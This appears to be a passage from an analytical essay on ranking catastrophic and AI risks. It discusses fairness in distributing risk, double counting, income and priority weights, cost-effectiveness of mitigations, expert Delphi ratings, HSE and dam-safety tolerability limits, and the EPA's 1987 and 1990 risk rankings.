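The conflict depends on the risks being independent. If a coin toss decided whether Ann or Bob died, each would face a 50% risk, with no added chance of both dying. This is fairer than choosing one of them outright, but a function of the number of deaths has the same value either way, because exactly one person dies. So the theorem shows that the number of deaths is too little information for judging fairness, not that fairness always makes catastrophes more likely.

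The conflict also matters less in a large population. If everyone on the island faced an independent 0.1% risk of death, instead of 1,000 people facing certain death, the toll would be roughly 940 to 1,060 rather than exactly 1,000. Few people would call the upper end of that range a new catastrophe. The pathogen is catastrophic because it would kill the islanders together, and their equal chances of dying have little to do with it.

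Evidence on what people prefer is mixed. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) compares the certain loss of one unidentified person in a population of *N* with an independent risk of 1/*N* for each person. In a large population, the independent risks give about a 37% chance of no deaths, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more. Most people showed catastrophe aversion, preferring the certain loss, whereas Keeney had derived the opposite preference from equity. However, if the unidentified victim is equally likely to be anyone, each person's chance of dying is the same in both options, so people could prefer the certain loss and still object strongly to singling out one known person.

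In a later review, *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, however, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it in studies from psychology, behavioural economics and the decision sciences. A government that gives extra weight to large disasters therefore can't assume that the public shares its preference. It could still have good reasons for doing so, such as the difficulty of rebuilding when nobody outside the disaster area is left to help.

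### Fair chances and fair outcomes

The coin toss between Ann and Bob resembles an example that the economist Peter Diamond published in 1967. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, retells it with a prize that only one of two people can have. Whether Ann is simply given the prize or they toss a coin for it, one person ends up with the prize and the other with nothing. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a chance.

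Economists call this *ex ante* equity, or equity before the event. *Ex post* equity, or equity after the event, concerns how people end up. The philosopher John Broome replied to Diamond that a fair chance can be part of how well things go for Bob. Losing after a fair toss would then be better for Bob than losing without one, and an analyst could prefer the toss while judging only outcomes. Fleurbaey assumes that the figures for well-being already include anything that matters about fairness, and leaves a fuller treatment to later research.

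An analyst who looks only at people's chances can choose a policy that is certain to produce a result the analyst considers worse. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, gives an example with two people. Under one policy, a coin toss decides which of them has a lifetime well-being of 70 and which has 30. Under the other, both get slightly less than 50, say 49. An analyst who compares expectations will choose the coin toss because it gives each person an expected 50. But if the analyst cares enough about inequality to prefer 49 each to a split of 70 and 30, either result of the toss is worse than the alternative.

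Fleurbaey uses climate change to make the same objection. Suppose that climate change will either help cold regions and harm hot ones or do the reverse, and that both results are much worse than no climate change. If everyone has an equal chance of gaining or losing, an analyst who looks only at each person's expected outcome could call climate change harmless while knowing that the result will be bad. Adler and Fleurbaey both appeal to an imaginary adviser who shares the analyst's values and knows what will happen. The adviser would reject the policy in every case, so the analyst should reject it too.

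Judging only outcomes has a different drawback. Lillian and Maya would each choose the coin toss for themselves, because an expected 50 is more than 49, so an analyst who chooses 49 each overrules both of them. Adler accepts this, arguing that they agree only because neither knows who will lose. This argument seems right for Lillian and Maya, since one of them would certainly regret the toss. It is less convincing when everybody will share the same fate, because then nobody gains at anyone else's expense.

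### Giving priority to people who are worse off

Adler favours *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. An analyst can apply this view by adding up the square roots of people's well-being, or another function that rises more and more slowly as well-being increases. With square roots, raising one person's well-being from 36 to 49 counts as much as raising another's from 100 to 121, because each change adds one to the total.

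The function can apply to people's expected well-being before the event or to their actual well-being after it. Fleurbaey instead proposes finding, for each possible outcome, the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then taking the expected value of that level. If the function is the square root, an outcome with one person at 100 and another at 36 is as good as one with both at 64, so its level is 64.

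In this table, Ann and Bob each have a lifetime well-being of 100 if they survive and 36 if they die early. The expected number of deaths is one in every case. Higher scores are better. The last column uses Bovens's measure of concern about catastrophes, which takes the square root of the average well-being in each possible outcome.

| Who dies | Priority before the event | Priority after the event | Fleurbaey's method | Catastrophe aversion |
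|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, for certain | 16.0 | 16 | 64 | 68 |
| Ann or Bob, by coin toss | 16.5 | 16 | 64 | 68 |
| Each with an independent 50% chance | 16.5 | 16 | 66 | 66 |
| Both or neither, with equal chances | 16.5 | 16 | 68 | 64 |

The coin toss scores better than Ann's certain death only in the priority-before-the-event column. All four cases score the same under priority after the event, the method Adler defends. An official who used this method would have no reason to hold a lottery and no special reason to prevent the deaths from happening together.

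Fleurbaey's method and catastrophe aversion rank the cases in nearly opposite orders. Fleurbaey's scores are highest when both people share the same fate, because no one ends up worse off than anyone else. Fleurbaey considers this reasonable because, for a given number of expected deaths, a hazard that kills everyone or no one has the best chance of killing no one. Giving priority to the worse off can therefore mean less concern about catastrophes.

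Fleurbaey's method also has a practical problem, because its ranking of two policies can depend on people whom neither policy affects. In one of Adler's examples, changing only a bystander's well-being reverses the ranking of two policies that affect two other people. An analyst might even need to know how well off past generations were. Fleurbaey acknowledges this drawback but thinks the practical consequences would rarely be shocking. This dependence would be awkward for a risk register, since officials comparing two cyberattacks in one region could get a different answer after a good harvest in another.

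### Counting vulnerability twice

Published rankings mix how large a risk is with who bears it. A common mistake would be to multiply a severity score by a vulnerability score when the severity score already reflects vulnerability, which counts vulnerability twice.

Suppose that an equally likely ransomware attack threatens two hospital networks, one small and poorly protected and the other large and better protected:

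| Network | Appointments at risk | Share lost in an attack | Appointments lost | Lost appointments × share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, weak defences | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| Large, better defences | 30,000 | 15% | 4,500 | 675 |

The large network would lose more appointments. Multiplying each network's loss by the share of appointments it lost counts that share twice and ranks the small network far higher, although neither attack has changed. The disaster formula of hazard times exposure times vulnerability avoids this because the hazard term describes the event without regard to how well people can withstand it.

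The Delphi study's ratings aren't suited to this kind of multiplication. Saeri and colleagues asked experts how much harm each risk would do worldwide, and an expert can't answer that without considering how many people AI could reach and how badly they would suffer. The study's definition of vulnerability covers the same two things, exposure and sensitivity. Saeri and colleagues report the two sets of ratings separately, but a reader who wants a single priority score might be tempted to combine them.

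The study's severity ranking already partly reflects how harms and benefits are distributed. Unequal treatment is one of the ten areas of harm on its scale, and its description of power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of benefits and greater inequality. An expert who followed the instructions would already have rated power centralisation as more severe because it makes society less equal. Adding a weight for inequality to the ranking would count it twice.

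An analyst can check whether vulnerability is being counted twice by asking whether the severity estimate would fall if the people at risk were better protected. If it would, the estimate already includes vulnerability. The analyst might still give extra weight to harm suffered by poor or sick people as a matter of fairness. But that is a moral judgment about how much their losses matter, and it needs a different justification from a forecast of those losses.

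### When a country can lose everything and stay below the threshold

A disaster for a small population can fall below a fixed threshold. If a country that produces $20 billion a year lost all of that output, the loss would still be far below the Delphi scale's $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe. In a $30 trillion economy, a $100 billion loss would be about 0.3% of a year's output.

The threshold for deaths has the same effect. A country of 800,000 people could lose its entire population without reaching the million deaths the scale requires. The event would count as "severe", the same level as an accident that killed 100 people elsewhere.

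This may be reasonable in a ranking of worldwide harm, which counts 800,000 deaths as less severe than a million wherever they happen. But the small country's government would be unwise to adopt the ranking as its own. A loss of 20% of national output or 1% of the population might be a better threshold for that government.

Thresholds based on the share of a population affected can mislead in the other direction, since half of a town of 10,000 is 5,000 people, while 5% of a country of 100 million is 5 million. Reporting both the number and the share avoids having to choose between them and requires one extra column.

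Small groups within large countries need the same attention. An AI-enabled attack that destroyed the only records of a language with 3,000 speakers would barely change national statistics. But the speakers might consider it the end of their culture, and no other country could replace the records.

### Weighting losses by income

Losing $1,000 usually hurts a poor person more than a rich one. *Distributional weights* adjust for this by multiplying each loss by a number that depends on the income of the people who bear it. A simple version divides a reference income by their actual income. These invented scams use a reference income of $60,000:

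| | Total loss | Victims' income | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam aimed at low-paid workers | $1 billion | $20,000 | 3 | $3 billion |
| Scam aimed at wealthy investors | $3 billion | $200,000 | 0.3 | $0.9 billion |

A weighted loss is the amount that would do roughly the same damage to people earning $60,000. The investors lose three times as much money as the workers, but the workers' weighted loss is more than three times the investors'.

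The order depends on how quickly the weights fall as income rises, not on the reference income. Doubling the reference income to $120,000 would double both weighted losses. An analyst can change how quickly the weights fall by raising the ratio of incomes to a power, which is 1 in the table. At a power of 0, the losses are unweighted and the investors' loss ranks first. At 0.5, the workers' weighted loss is slightly larger, at $1.73 billion compared with $1.64 billion for the investors. The order changes at a power of about 0.48, so a reader who prefers a different power from the analyst's can see whether it would change the ranking.

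Weights of this kind work best for small losses. If the $1 billion came from one million workers, each would lose $1,000, or 5% of a year's income. If it came from 100,000 workers, each would lose $10,000, or 50%. The simple weights give $3 billion in both cases. A formula based on the logarithm of income matches these weights for small losses but also counts each extra dollar a worker loses as more harmful than the last. It gives about $3.1 billion when a million workers share the loss and $4.2 billion when 100,000 do. Average income alone therefore doesn't describe how the loss is distributed.

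Deaths need separate treatment because the effect of income weights depends on how the analyst values a life. Suppose an analyst sets the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people would pay for safety, at 100 times their income. A worker's death would count as $2 million and an investor's as $20 million. Applying the income weights of 3 and 0.3 would make both figures $6 million. But if the analyst had used one average value for everyone, the weights would make a worker's death count ten times as much as an investor's, which few people who support the weights would intend.

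Giving priority to the worse off doesn't always favour them when lives are at stake, because a person with a better life has more to lose. Adler compares Ellie and Frank, who are the same age and face the same risks, but Ellie is always better off. If both are 40 and could live to 80, and each year adds 2 points to Ellie's lifetime well-being and 1 to Frank's, then saving Ellie adds 80 points and saving Frank adds 40. An analyst who adds up well-being would save Ellie. One who gives moderate priority to the worse off, by adding up the logarithms of well-being instead, would count the two equally, because living to 80 doubles each person's lifetime well-being. Frank comes first only if the priority is stronger.

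Age can matter much more than income. In one of Adler's simulations, which used that moderate degree of priority, a small reduction in risk counted 5.3 times as much for a 20-year-old as for a low-income 60-year-old. Among people of the same age, income hardly changed the result. An official who applied this method to epidemics would give a pathogen that mainly kills young adults a much higher priority than one that kills the same number of pensioners. The official should say so, because many people believe every life saved counts equally.

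### Who bears the risk of human extinction

If everyone died, the outcome would score as perfectly equal on a measure of inequality, because everyone alive would have faced the same risk. This is a good reason never to use such a measure without also giving the number of deaths.

Some people would still lose more than others in an extinction. A five-year-old would lose most of a lifetime, and a 90-year-old only a few years. The difference between generations is larger, because people who would have been born after the disaster would never live at all, while earlier generations had already lived their lives.

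Fleurbaey argues that the appeal of catastrophe avoidance is an "illusion" that comes from worrying that a disaster in one generation will prevent later ones from existing. Fleurbaey's framework already includes everyone relevant, with future people among them if needed, so an analyst who has counted their losses should not add an extra penalty for catastrophe.

This argument is a useful warning against another kind of double counting, but it doesn't settle how to count extinction, because Fleurbaey's model has a fixed population and extinction would change who ever exists. Whether people who are never born lose anything is disputed, and the answer affects the size of the risk as well as its distribution. In a population of 8 billion, a 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths. Also counting 100 billion future lives would raise the expected loss to 1.08 billion lives,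 more than 13 times as many.

Fleurbaey's framework also implies that if everyone is sure to share the same fate, a gamble that raises everyone's expected well-being is an improvement. Many people will find this hard to accept when the gamble risks extinction. Suppose everyone now has a lifetime well-being of 50, and a new AI system has a 98% chance of raising it to 60 and a 2% chance of killing everyone, which would reduce it to 20. Expected well-being would rise to 59.2, so the principle favours building the system. Including future generations could reverse this result. So could dropping the assumption that everyone benefits equally, since the system's owners would probably gain much more than other people.

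The same individual risk can also be more or less fair depending on who chose it. Keeney's companion paper, *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980), notes that with projects such as power plants, one small group often bears the risk while a different group gets the benefit. With extinction, everybody bears the risk, but a small group may decide whether to take it. An engineer who joins an AI company for a high salary and a farmer who has never heard of the company could both face a 1% chance of dying from its work, but only the engineer agreed to take that risk.

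The Delphi ratings show a similar gap for AI risks in general. Experts considered affected members of the public highly vulnerable but only minimally or moderately responsible for dealing with the risks. They assigned most of the responsibility to general-purpose AI developers, governments and other governance actors. Saeri and colleagues call this separation between those who can reduce a risk and those who suffer from it a form of moral hazard, because the people in control don't bear the full consequences of their choices. Extinction would narrow the gap because developers would die too, but it would not give anyone else a say in those choices.

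Consent is difficult to obtain for a risk this large. Children and future people can't give it, and a vote would still impose the risk on anyone who voted against it. Even willing adults would need a reasonable idea of the odds to consent, and informed groups disagree widely about them. A ranking could record who makes the decision, who expects to benefit and whether the people at risk had any part in the decision, though this wouldn't solve the problem of consent.

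### One score or several

Some researchers have tried to combine the size of a risk and its distribution in one formula. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) puts the number of deaths, equity before the event and equity after it into a single model. *Technical Note—Measuring Equity in Public Risk* (1985) develops separate measures of the two kinds of equity and uses them with the number of deaths to rank options.

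One advantage of a combined score is that it makes trade-offs explicit. A government with one budget has to decide whether preventing 1,000 scattered deaths is worth more than removing a 0.1% chance of a million deaths. Without a stated rule, officials will still make that trade-off, and may make it differently each time. With a formula, they have to state how much weight they give fairness, and others can check whether they apply it consistently. A single score is also easier to use. A table of 24 risks with six columns contains 144 figures, and busy ministers may look only at the column they already care about.

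The main argument for separate figures is that people can agree on the facts but disagree about the weights. In the income example, someone who doesn't accept the weights can still use the unweighted losses and the victims' incomes, but can't use a single score. Separate figures also make mistakes easier to find. If a risk moves up the ranking, readers can see whether more people are likely to die or whether officials have put more weight on who the victims are.

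No formula can satisfy every reasonable idea of fairness. Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, examined six fairness conditions for two people exposed to a deadly hazard and worked out which can hold together. Anyone who designs a combined score has to give up some of these conditions, and readers should be able to find out which ones. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013) checked several ways of valuing risk reductions for properties such as risk equity and catastrophe aversion. An organisation could test its formula on simple cases like Ann and Bob's before using it on real ones.

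Bovens describes a compromise that ranks the concerns instead of weighting them. An official might first choose the option with the least individual risk and consider the chance of catastrophe only to break a tie. This avoids having to decide how much weight fairness deserves. But even a tiny reduction in individual risk would then outweigh any increase in the chance of losing everyone, which makes the method a poor fit for catastrophic risks.

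Reporting size and distribution side by side is the better default for a published ranking, because its readers have different responsibilities and values. A body that has to allocate money can add a combined score, as long as it publishes the weights. On the island, officials might count each death twice in an event that kills more than 10,000 people. The pathogen would then score 2,000 and the other two risks 1,000 each. An islander who would give those deaths the same weight as any others, or ten times as much, could easily recalculate the scores.

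## Choosing what to act on first

The largest risk is not always the best one to tackle first. A government may have no affordable way to reduce it, while a cheap change could halve a smaller risk. A ranking by size doesn't show how much each intervention would cost or how much harm it would prevent.

### Harm prevented per dollar

One common rule is to spend the next dollar where it prevents the most harm. The invented health authority expects 10 deaths over five years from an engineered epidemic, 5 from ransomware and 3 from a faulty AI tool for reading scans. Suppose it can choose from these measures, with invented costs and effects:

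| Measure | Expected deaths without it | Deaths prevented | Cost | Deaths prevented per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile protective equipment for an epidemic | 10 | 1 | $10 million | 0.1 |
| Keep offline backups and rehearse working on paper | 5 | 2 | $4 million | 0.5 |
| Have a radiologist check the tool's readings | 3 | 1.5 | $1 million | 1.5 |

The smallest risk comes first, because checking the readings prevents 15 times as many deaths per dollar as the stockpile. With $10 million, the authority could buy the stockpile and prevent one death, or buy the other two measures, prevent 3.5 deaths and have $5 million left.

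The rule can fail when measures can't be partly funded. With only $4 million, the authority would buy the radiologist's checks first and have too little left for the backups, even though the backups would prevent more deaths (2 rather than 1.5).

The answer also depends on whose deaths the authority counts. Suppose it could spend $10 million on a national system for screening DNA orders, which would prevent one expected death in each of the country's 50 regions. That is 5 deaths prevented per $1 million, more than any option in the table. If the authority counted only deaths in its own region, it would credit the system with preventing one expected death for the same $10 million and rank it last.

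No single agency can compare every use of public money. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Britain. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it explains that when it considers a railway safety measure, it can't ask whether the health service would make better use of the money. That decision belongs to the government. HSE also checks for side effects, since banning one solvent may lead factories to use a more dangerous one.

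A risk matrix doesn't show how much a safety measure costs or how far it reduces a risk, which is one reason Cox warns against using the matrix's categories to divide money between measures. Two risks in the same red cell might cost $1 million and $100 million to remove. The bands can also hide what a measure achieves. On the UK register's scale, cutting a likelihood from 24% to 6% removes three-quarters of the risk but leaves it in band 4, while a cut from 5.1% to 4.9% moves a risk down a band.

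### When one measure reduces several risks

Looking for the best measure against each risk separately can miss a measure that helps with many. Saeri and colleagues point out that the same AI model can help people carry out cyberattacks, spread disinformation and develop weapons. Safeguards on the model itself could reduce all three risks, for example by filtering users' requests and the model's answers, or by protecting its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

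Suppose two measures cost the same. One prevents 8 expected deaths from weapons, and the other prevents 5 from weapons, 4 from cyberattacks and 3 from fraud. An official responsible only for weapons would choose the first, although the second prevents 12 expected deaths in total. The total has to count each death once, even where the risk categories overlap.

Slowing a race between developers could have a similarly broad effect. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, one of the Delphi researchers, as calling competitive dynamics an "instrumental risk that creates other risks". Technical safeguards have limits too. Saeri and colleagues attribute the concentration of power partly to market structure, which is a matter for competition policy and labour law rather than a company's safety team.

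### What experts expected mitigation to achieve

In the Delphi study's pragmatic-mitigations scenario, which assumes "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks, expected severity fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. These are the changes in the chance of catastrophe by 2030 for five of the worst risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the chance removed |
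|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |

The chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks. It was 12% each for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm, and 11% each for power centralisation and for inequality and unemployment. It stayed at least 5% for every risk.

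These results are weak evidence of which risks are easiest to reduce, or most *tractable*, because, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, a risk that starts higher has more room to fall. If mitigation halved every risk, one that started at 20% would fall by 10 percentage points and one that started at 10% by only 5. The last column of the table corrects for the starting level. Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities differ in that column, although both fell by nearly 10 points.

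But even the last column compares risks under different imagined policies. The researchers described the mitigations only briefly to avoid steering the answers, so participants imagined the details themselves. For dangerous capabilities, one participant imagined controls on computing power and compulsory tests before release. For power centralisation, another assumed that the mitigations "target safety, not competition" and that antitrust cases would move slowly. Power centralisation may therefore have fallen less because participants left out the policies most likely to reduce it.

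The format may also explain part of the fall. People who have just rated a risk without safeguards will usually give a lower figure when asked to assume safeguards. One participant noticed that their estimates had moved by about 5 percentage points and wondered how much of that came from preferring round numbers.

The survey did not cover particular measures, their costs or their side effects. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study on these questions. Until someone does one, officials can learn from the results that experts expect ordinary efforts to help, but not which effort to fund.

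### Who should act

The experts also rated how responsible each of the seven kinds of actor is for addressing each risk. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors usually received medians of 4 to 5 out of 5. Affected stakeholders received 2 to 3, and users were rated at most moderately responsible in the main results. (The paper's discussion is less consistent and describes users as moderately to highly responsible for many risks.)

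The experts gave a single rating for how "responsible" an actor was, which combined its obligation to lead, its ability to help, and the extent to which it causes the harm. A regulator and a developer could therefore both score 5, the regulator because it ought to act and the developer because it built the dangerous model.

Saeri and colleagues interpret the gap between responsibility and vulnerability as moral hazard, because developers can profit from risks that harm others. In a hypothetical case, a developer could save $100 million by skipping a safety test, but this would cause $1 billion of expected harm to outsiders. If courts would make the developer pay for 5% of the harm, it would expect to pay $50 million and still gain $50 million by skipping the test. If it had to pay for more than 10%, running the test would be the better financial choice.

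Moral hazard is a plausible account of developers' incentives, but the ratings alone don't establish it. Saeri and colleagues point out that the same gap exists in aviation, where passengers are the most vulnerable and manufacturers and regulators are the most responsible. Flying is safe partly because standards, enforcement and liability give manufacturers strong reasons to be careful. The case for moral hazard in AI therefore depends on those mechanisms being weak, which the survey did not measure. The vulnerability ratings for developers, which reflect lawsuits and regulation, also suggest that developers would bear some of the consequences.

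The argument is strongest for the worst disasters. No company can pay for damage worth many times its own value, and after human extinction nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. One participant suggested that developers jointly own an insurance company, which would set minimum safety standards and police its members. Developers would then have a financial reason to watch each other. But a fund large enough to cover a cyberattack would still be too small to cover a pandemic.

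Some participants put more of the responsibility on users. One compared AI to a knife and argued that if the law held manufacturers more responsible than attackers, manufacturers would make only blunt knives and attackers would switch to clubs. Another wrote that most toxic AI content comes from users who deliberately provoke it. A third argued that call centres, not chatbot makers, should look after workers who lose their jobs to chatbots.

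These participants are right that users share the blame for some harms. A scammer is more to blame for a scam than the company whose model wrote the messages. But the most blameworthy person may be the least likely to prevent the harm, since scammers won't adopt safeguards against themselves. A model also differs from a knife because it can help thousands of attackers at once, and its developer can change it for all of them. When people use AI carelessly at work, their organisation often has more control than the developer because it decides whether anyone checks the output.

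### Limits instead of rankings

A ranking only compares risks with each other, so even the top risk may be trivial, or the bottom one severe. A *tolerability limit* is a level of risk above which a regulator requires action, regardless of what else is on the list.

HSE's version grew out of work on nuclear power. It published the first edition in 1988, following a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, and later extended the approach to other industries. It divides risks into three regions:

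- Unacceptable risks must come down, whatever the benefits of the activity, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it.
- Tolerable risks may continue if the people responsible keep them "as low as reasonably practicable", often shortened to ALARP.
- Broadly acceptable risks usually need no further action.

Cost still matters in the middle region. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million for most purposes, so a measure expected to prevent 0.1 deaths was worth about £100,000. A company can be required to pay more than this, unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. HSE's method sets a limit on risk to protect each person, and compares costs and benefits below that limit.

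The US Bureau of Reclamation, which owns 360 dams and dikes whose failure could do serious damage, uses a similar approach. Under its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), the case for action grows when a structure's yearly probability of failure exceeds 1 in 10,000. If a failure could kill more than 10 people, this threshold falls in proportion to the number of deaths, down to 1 in a million.

| Organisation | Event | Guideline: highest yearly chance |
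|---|---|---|
| HSE | Death of a particular worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| HSE | Death of a particular member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE | Industrial accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 |
| Bureau of Reclamation | Dam failure that kills up to 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Bureau of Reclamation | Dam failure that kills 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Bureau of Reclamation | Dam failure that kills 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 million |

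The guideline stops tightening at 1 in a million because the bureau thinks further spending would achieve little. Without that floor, very safe dams would compete for money with dams that are more likely to fail and easier to fix. This is reasonable for a fixed budget, but it means a dam that could kill 100,000 people has the same guideline as one that could kill 1,000. The bureau therefore asks engineers to look harder for practicable improvements as the possible death toll rises.

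Regulators often show such limits on a graph of frequency against deaths. An *F-N curve* plots how often events kill *N* or more people, while the bureau's *f-N* chart plots each way of failing separately. Suppose a dam has a 5 in 100,000 chance each year of a failure that kills 20 people, and a 2 in 100,000 chance of one that kills 200. The f-N chart shows each failure as its own point. The F-N curve shows 7 in 100,000 for 20 or more deaths, because both failures count, and 2 in 100,000 for 200 or more. *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, an article in a journal on hydropower and dams, describes F-N charts as more widely used than f-N charts among authorities that consider risk explicitly.

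The Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019) explains that risk estimates are too approximate for any of these figures to be a strict rule. The bureau avoided the title "tolerable risk criteria" for an earlier edition of its guidelines because it preferred to emphasise managing risk over tolerating it, according to the *Public Protection Guidelines Rationale*.

### Is a 10% chance of catastrophe intolerable?

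Saeri and colleagues say that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", and in their conclusion they say that most would. They cite two documents for this, both about American dams.

If the chance is the same each year, the figure is equivalent to a yearly probability of 1 − 0.9^(1/5), or about 2.1% (1 in 48). That is about 100 times HSE's yearly limit for an accident that kills 50 people, and about 21,000 times the Bureau of Reclamation's yearly guideline for a dam failure that could kill 1,000 or more.

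The result is different for individual risk. If the catastrophe killed one million of the world's 8 billion people at random, each person's yearly chance of dying in it would be about 1 in 380,000. HSE would normally place that in its tolerable region. The argument that the risk is intolerable therefore depends on how many people could die at once.

The comparison has several weaknesses:

- The limits cover deaths, but an AI "catastrophe" in the study could be a financial loss of $100 billion. Some participants divided that by five and wrote that scams and cyberattacks already cost more than $20 billion a year. They were describing losses that had already begun, which is very different from the chance that a dam will burst.
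- The limits apply to one dam or one industrial site, while the study covers all the AI in the world. If all 360 of the bureau's structures were exactly at 1 in 10,000 and failed independently, the chance of at least one failure in five years would be about 16%.
- HSE warns that its limit for 50 deaths applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit even a burst dam. The bureau says its guidelines make no claim about what risk society should accept.

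The 10% figure is also an average of beliefs, but this matters less than it may seem because the bureau relies on expert judgment too. Its engineers break each possible failure into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it, and check the result against the dam's design and condition. The Delphi experts gave one set of percentages for a whole category and had nothing like a dam to check them against.

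Even so, for some risks the gap is large enough that the claim holds after a heavy discount. Suppose that only one-hundredth of the 10% represents events that kill more than a million people. The yearly chance would be about 1 in 5,000, which is HSE's limit for just 50 deaths and 200 times the bureau's guideline for 1,000 or more. If the original 10% were divided equally among ten independent developers, each would have a yearly chance of about 0.2%, still ten times HSE's limit.

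Calling the risks from engineered weapons and dangerous capabilities "intolerable" is fair unless the experts are wrong by a very large factor. The comparison doesn't work for false information, because much of the expected harm may be financial. The claim about most risk frameworks needs more support than two documents on dams.

The two organisations also differ on what to do when an estimate is this uncertain. The Bureau of Reclamation would typically give only moderate priority to a dam whose risk is relatively high but poorly understood, and would first try to understand the risk better. HSE demands stricter precautions as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm could be irreversible. HSE's approach suits the worst AI risks better, because the disaster could happen before good evidence is available. The bureau's approach is sensible where a short study could resolve the uncertainty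 before anyone spends heavily.

### Setting a limit for AI

The thresholds in California's law and OpenAI's framework define how much harm counts as catastrophic or severe. A tolerability limit also needs a maximum yearly probability for that harm, which these thresholds don't set.

Some experts prefer *capability thresholds*, which are based on what a model can do. One Delphi participant proposed them along with compulsory testing and incident reporting. Under such a rule, a developer would have to add safeguards once tests showed, for example, that its model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen. Testers can check for that ability more easily than they can estimate the chance of an epidemic. But a capability threshold doesn't measure the risk that remains after the developer adds safeguards, so regulators would still need a limit on that risk to decide whether the safeguards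 were enough.

Showing that a model meets a limit would be difficult. Suppose a regulator adopted HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for attacks that kill 50 or more people, and expected 20 groups a year to try one attack each with a model's help. Each attempt would need a chance of success below about 1 in 100,000. If testers tried to get past the safeguards 300 times and always failed, they could be 95% confident only that the success rate was below about 1%. To be equally confident that it was below 1 in 100,000, they would need around 300,000 attempts, all of them failures.

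Testing several barriers separately would take far less work. If an attacker had to get past three barriers, each of which stopped 98% of those who reached it, the chance of passing all three would be 1 in 125,000. Testers could check each barrier with about 150 failed attempts. But they would have to test the second and third barriers against people able to beat the first, because attackers skilled enough to get past one barrier are more likely than most to get past the next.

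## Whether rankings have changed what governments and companies do

A government can mention a ranking and act in line with it without acting because of it. Suppose a minister quotes a ranking that puts cyberattacks first and then spends more on hospital computers. The minister may have decided on that spending a year earlier, after an attack closed a hospital. Showing that the ranking caused the spending would take evidence of what the minister would have done without the ranking, such as an earlier budget plan or the budget of a similar country with no ranking.

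Environmental regulators and emergency planners have worked with rankings for decades, and even there such evidence is scarce. For AI there is none yet.

### The EPA's two rankings

In an early attempt to compare very different dangers, staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed and ranked 31 environmental problems in a 1987 report called *Unfinished Business*. The EPA later told the Senate that it had never tried such a comprehensive comparison before. The report made some officials nervous. In *Comparing Environmental Risks*, Davies describes a meeting in the administrator's office where someone suggested giving the report to Congress in a plain brown wrapper with no author's name.

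The staff's estimates differed sharply from public opinion on several problems:

| Problem | Risk, according to EPA staff | Public concern in opinion polls |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution | Relatively high | Low |
| Global warming | Relatively high | Low |
| Hazardous waste sites | Relatively low | High |

*Comparative Risk*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes the agency staff's conclusion that the agency's priorities "appear more closely aligned with public opinion" than with the estimated risks.

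This mismatch may have been justified. According to the newsletter RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, *Unfinished Business* accepted that some problems may have been low risks because the EPA was already working on them. Suppose that toxic waste would kill 100 people a year without controls, that a cleanup programme cuts this to 5, and that indoor air pollution kills 20 and has no programme. Indoor air pollution ranks first by remaining deaths, but moving the whole cleanup budget to it would save at most 20 lives a year and cause 95 more deaths from toxic waste. The ranking is a better guide to where new money should go than to which existing programmes to close. EPA's *Report of the Cancer Work Group* (1987), one of the studies behind the ranking, warned against treating its order as a list of priorities for regulation.

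The ranking did influence the agency's next leaders. The Illinois Municipal Review (1990) reports that William Reilly, who became administrator in 1989, and his advisers were tired of reacting to a new "chemical of the month". They decided to revisit *Unfinished Business* and have senior managers consider which actions would most reduce the worst problems, given their cost and feasibility. Reilly also asked the agency's outside scientific advisers to review the 1987 ranking against newer data. The resulting second ranking, *Reducing Risk* (EPA Science Advisory Board, 1990), is the clearest documented effect of the first. It also examined ways to reduce the main risks and compare them better.

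It is much less clear that either report changed spending. In February 1991, President George H. W. Bush promised in a budget message to take risk into account when budgeting for threats to health and safety, but this doesn't show that spending changed. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported the advisory board's finding that the EPA's funding still followed public opinion more closely than scientific assessments. The board was partly reviewing the results of the 1987 study, so its finding may describe the old budget as much as the new one. That makes it uncertain evidence that the ranking had changed little after three years.

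An EPA administrator who fully accepted the ranking still could not have followed it freely. *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (Morgenstern, 1987) lists four obstacles: detailed instructions in the law, political and public pressure, the agency's own bureaucratic habits, and poor data. If Congress orders the EPA to clean up waste sites by a certain date, the agency has to pay for the work wherever waste sites rank. The ranking could therefore influence only the money that Congress left the agency free to move. The EPA's leaders cited the ranking and used it in their planning, but this does not show that the agency's spending changed as a result.

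### State projects and rankings by the public

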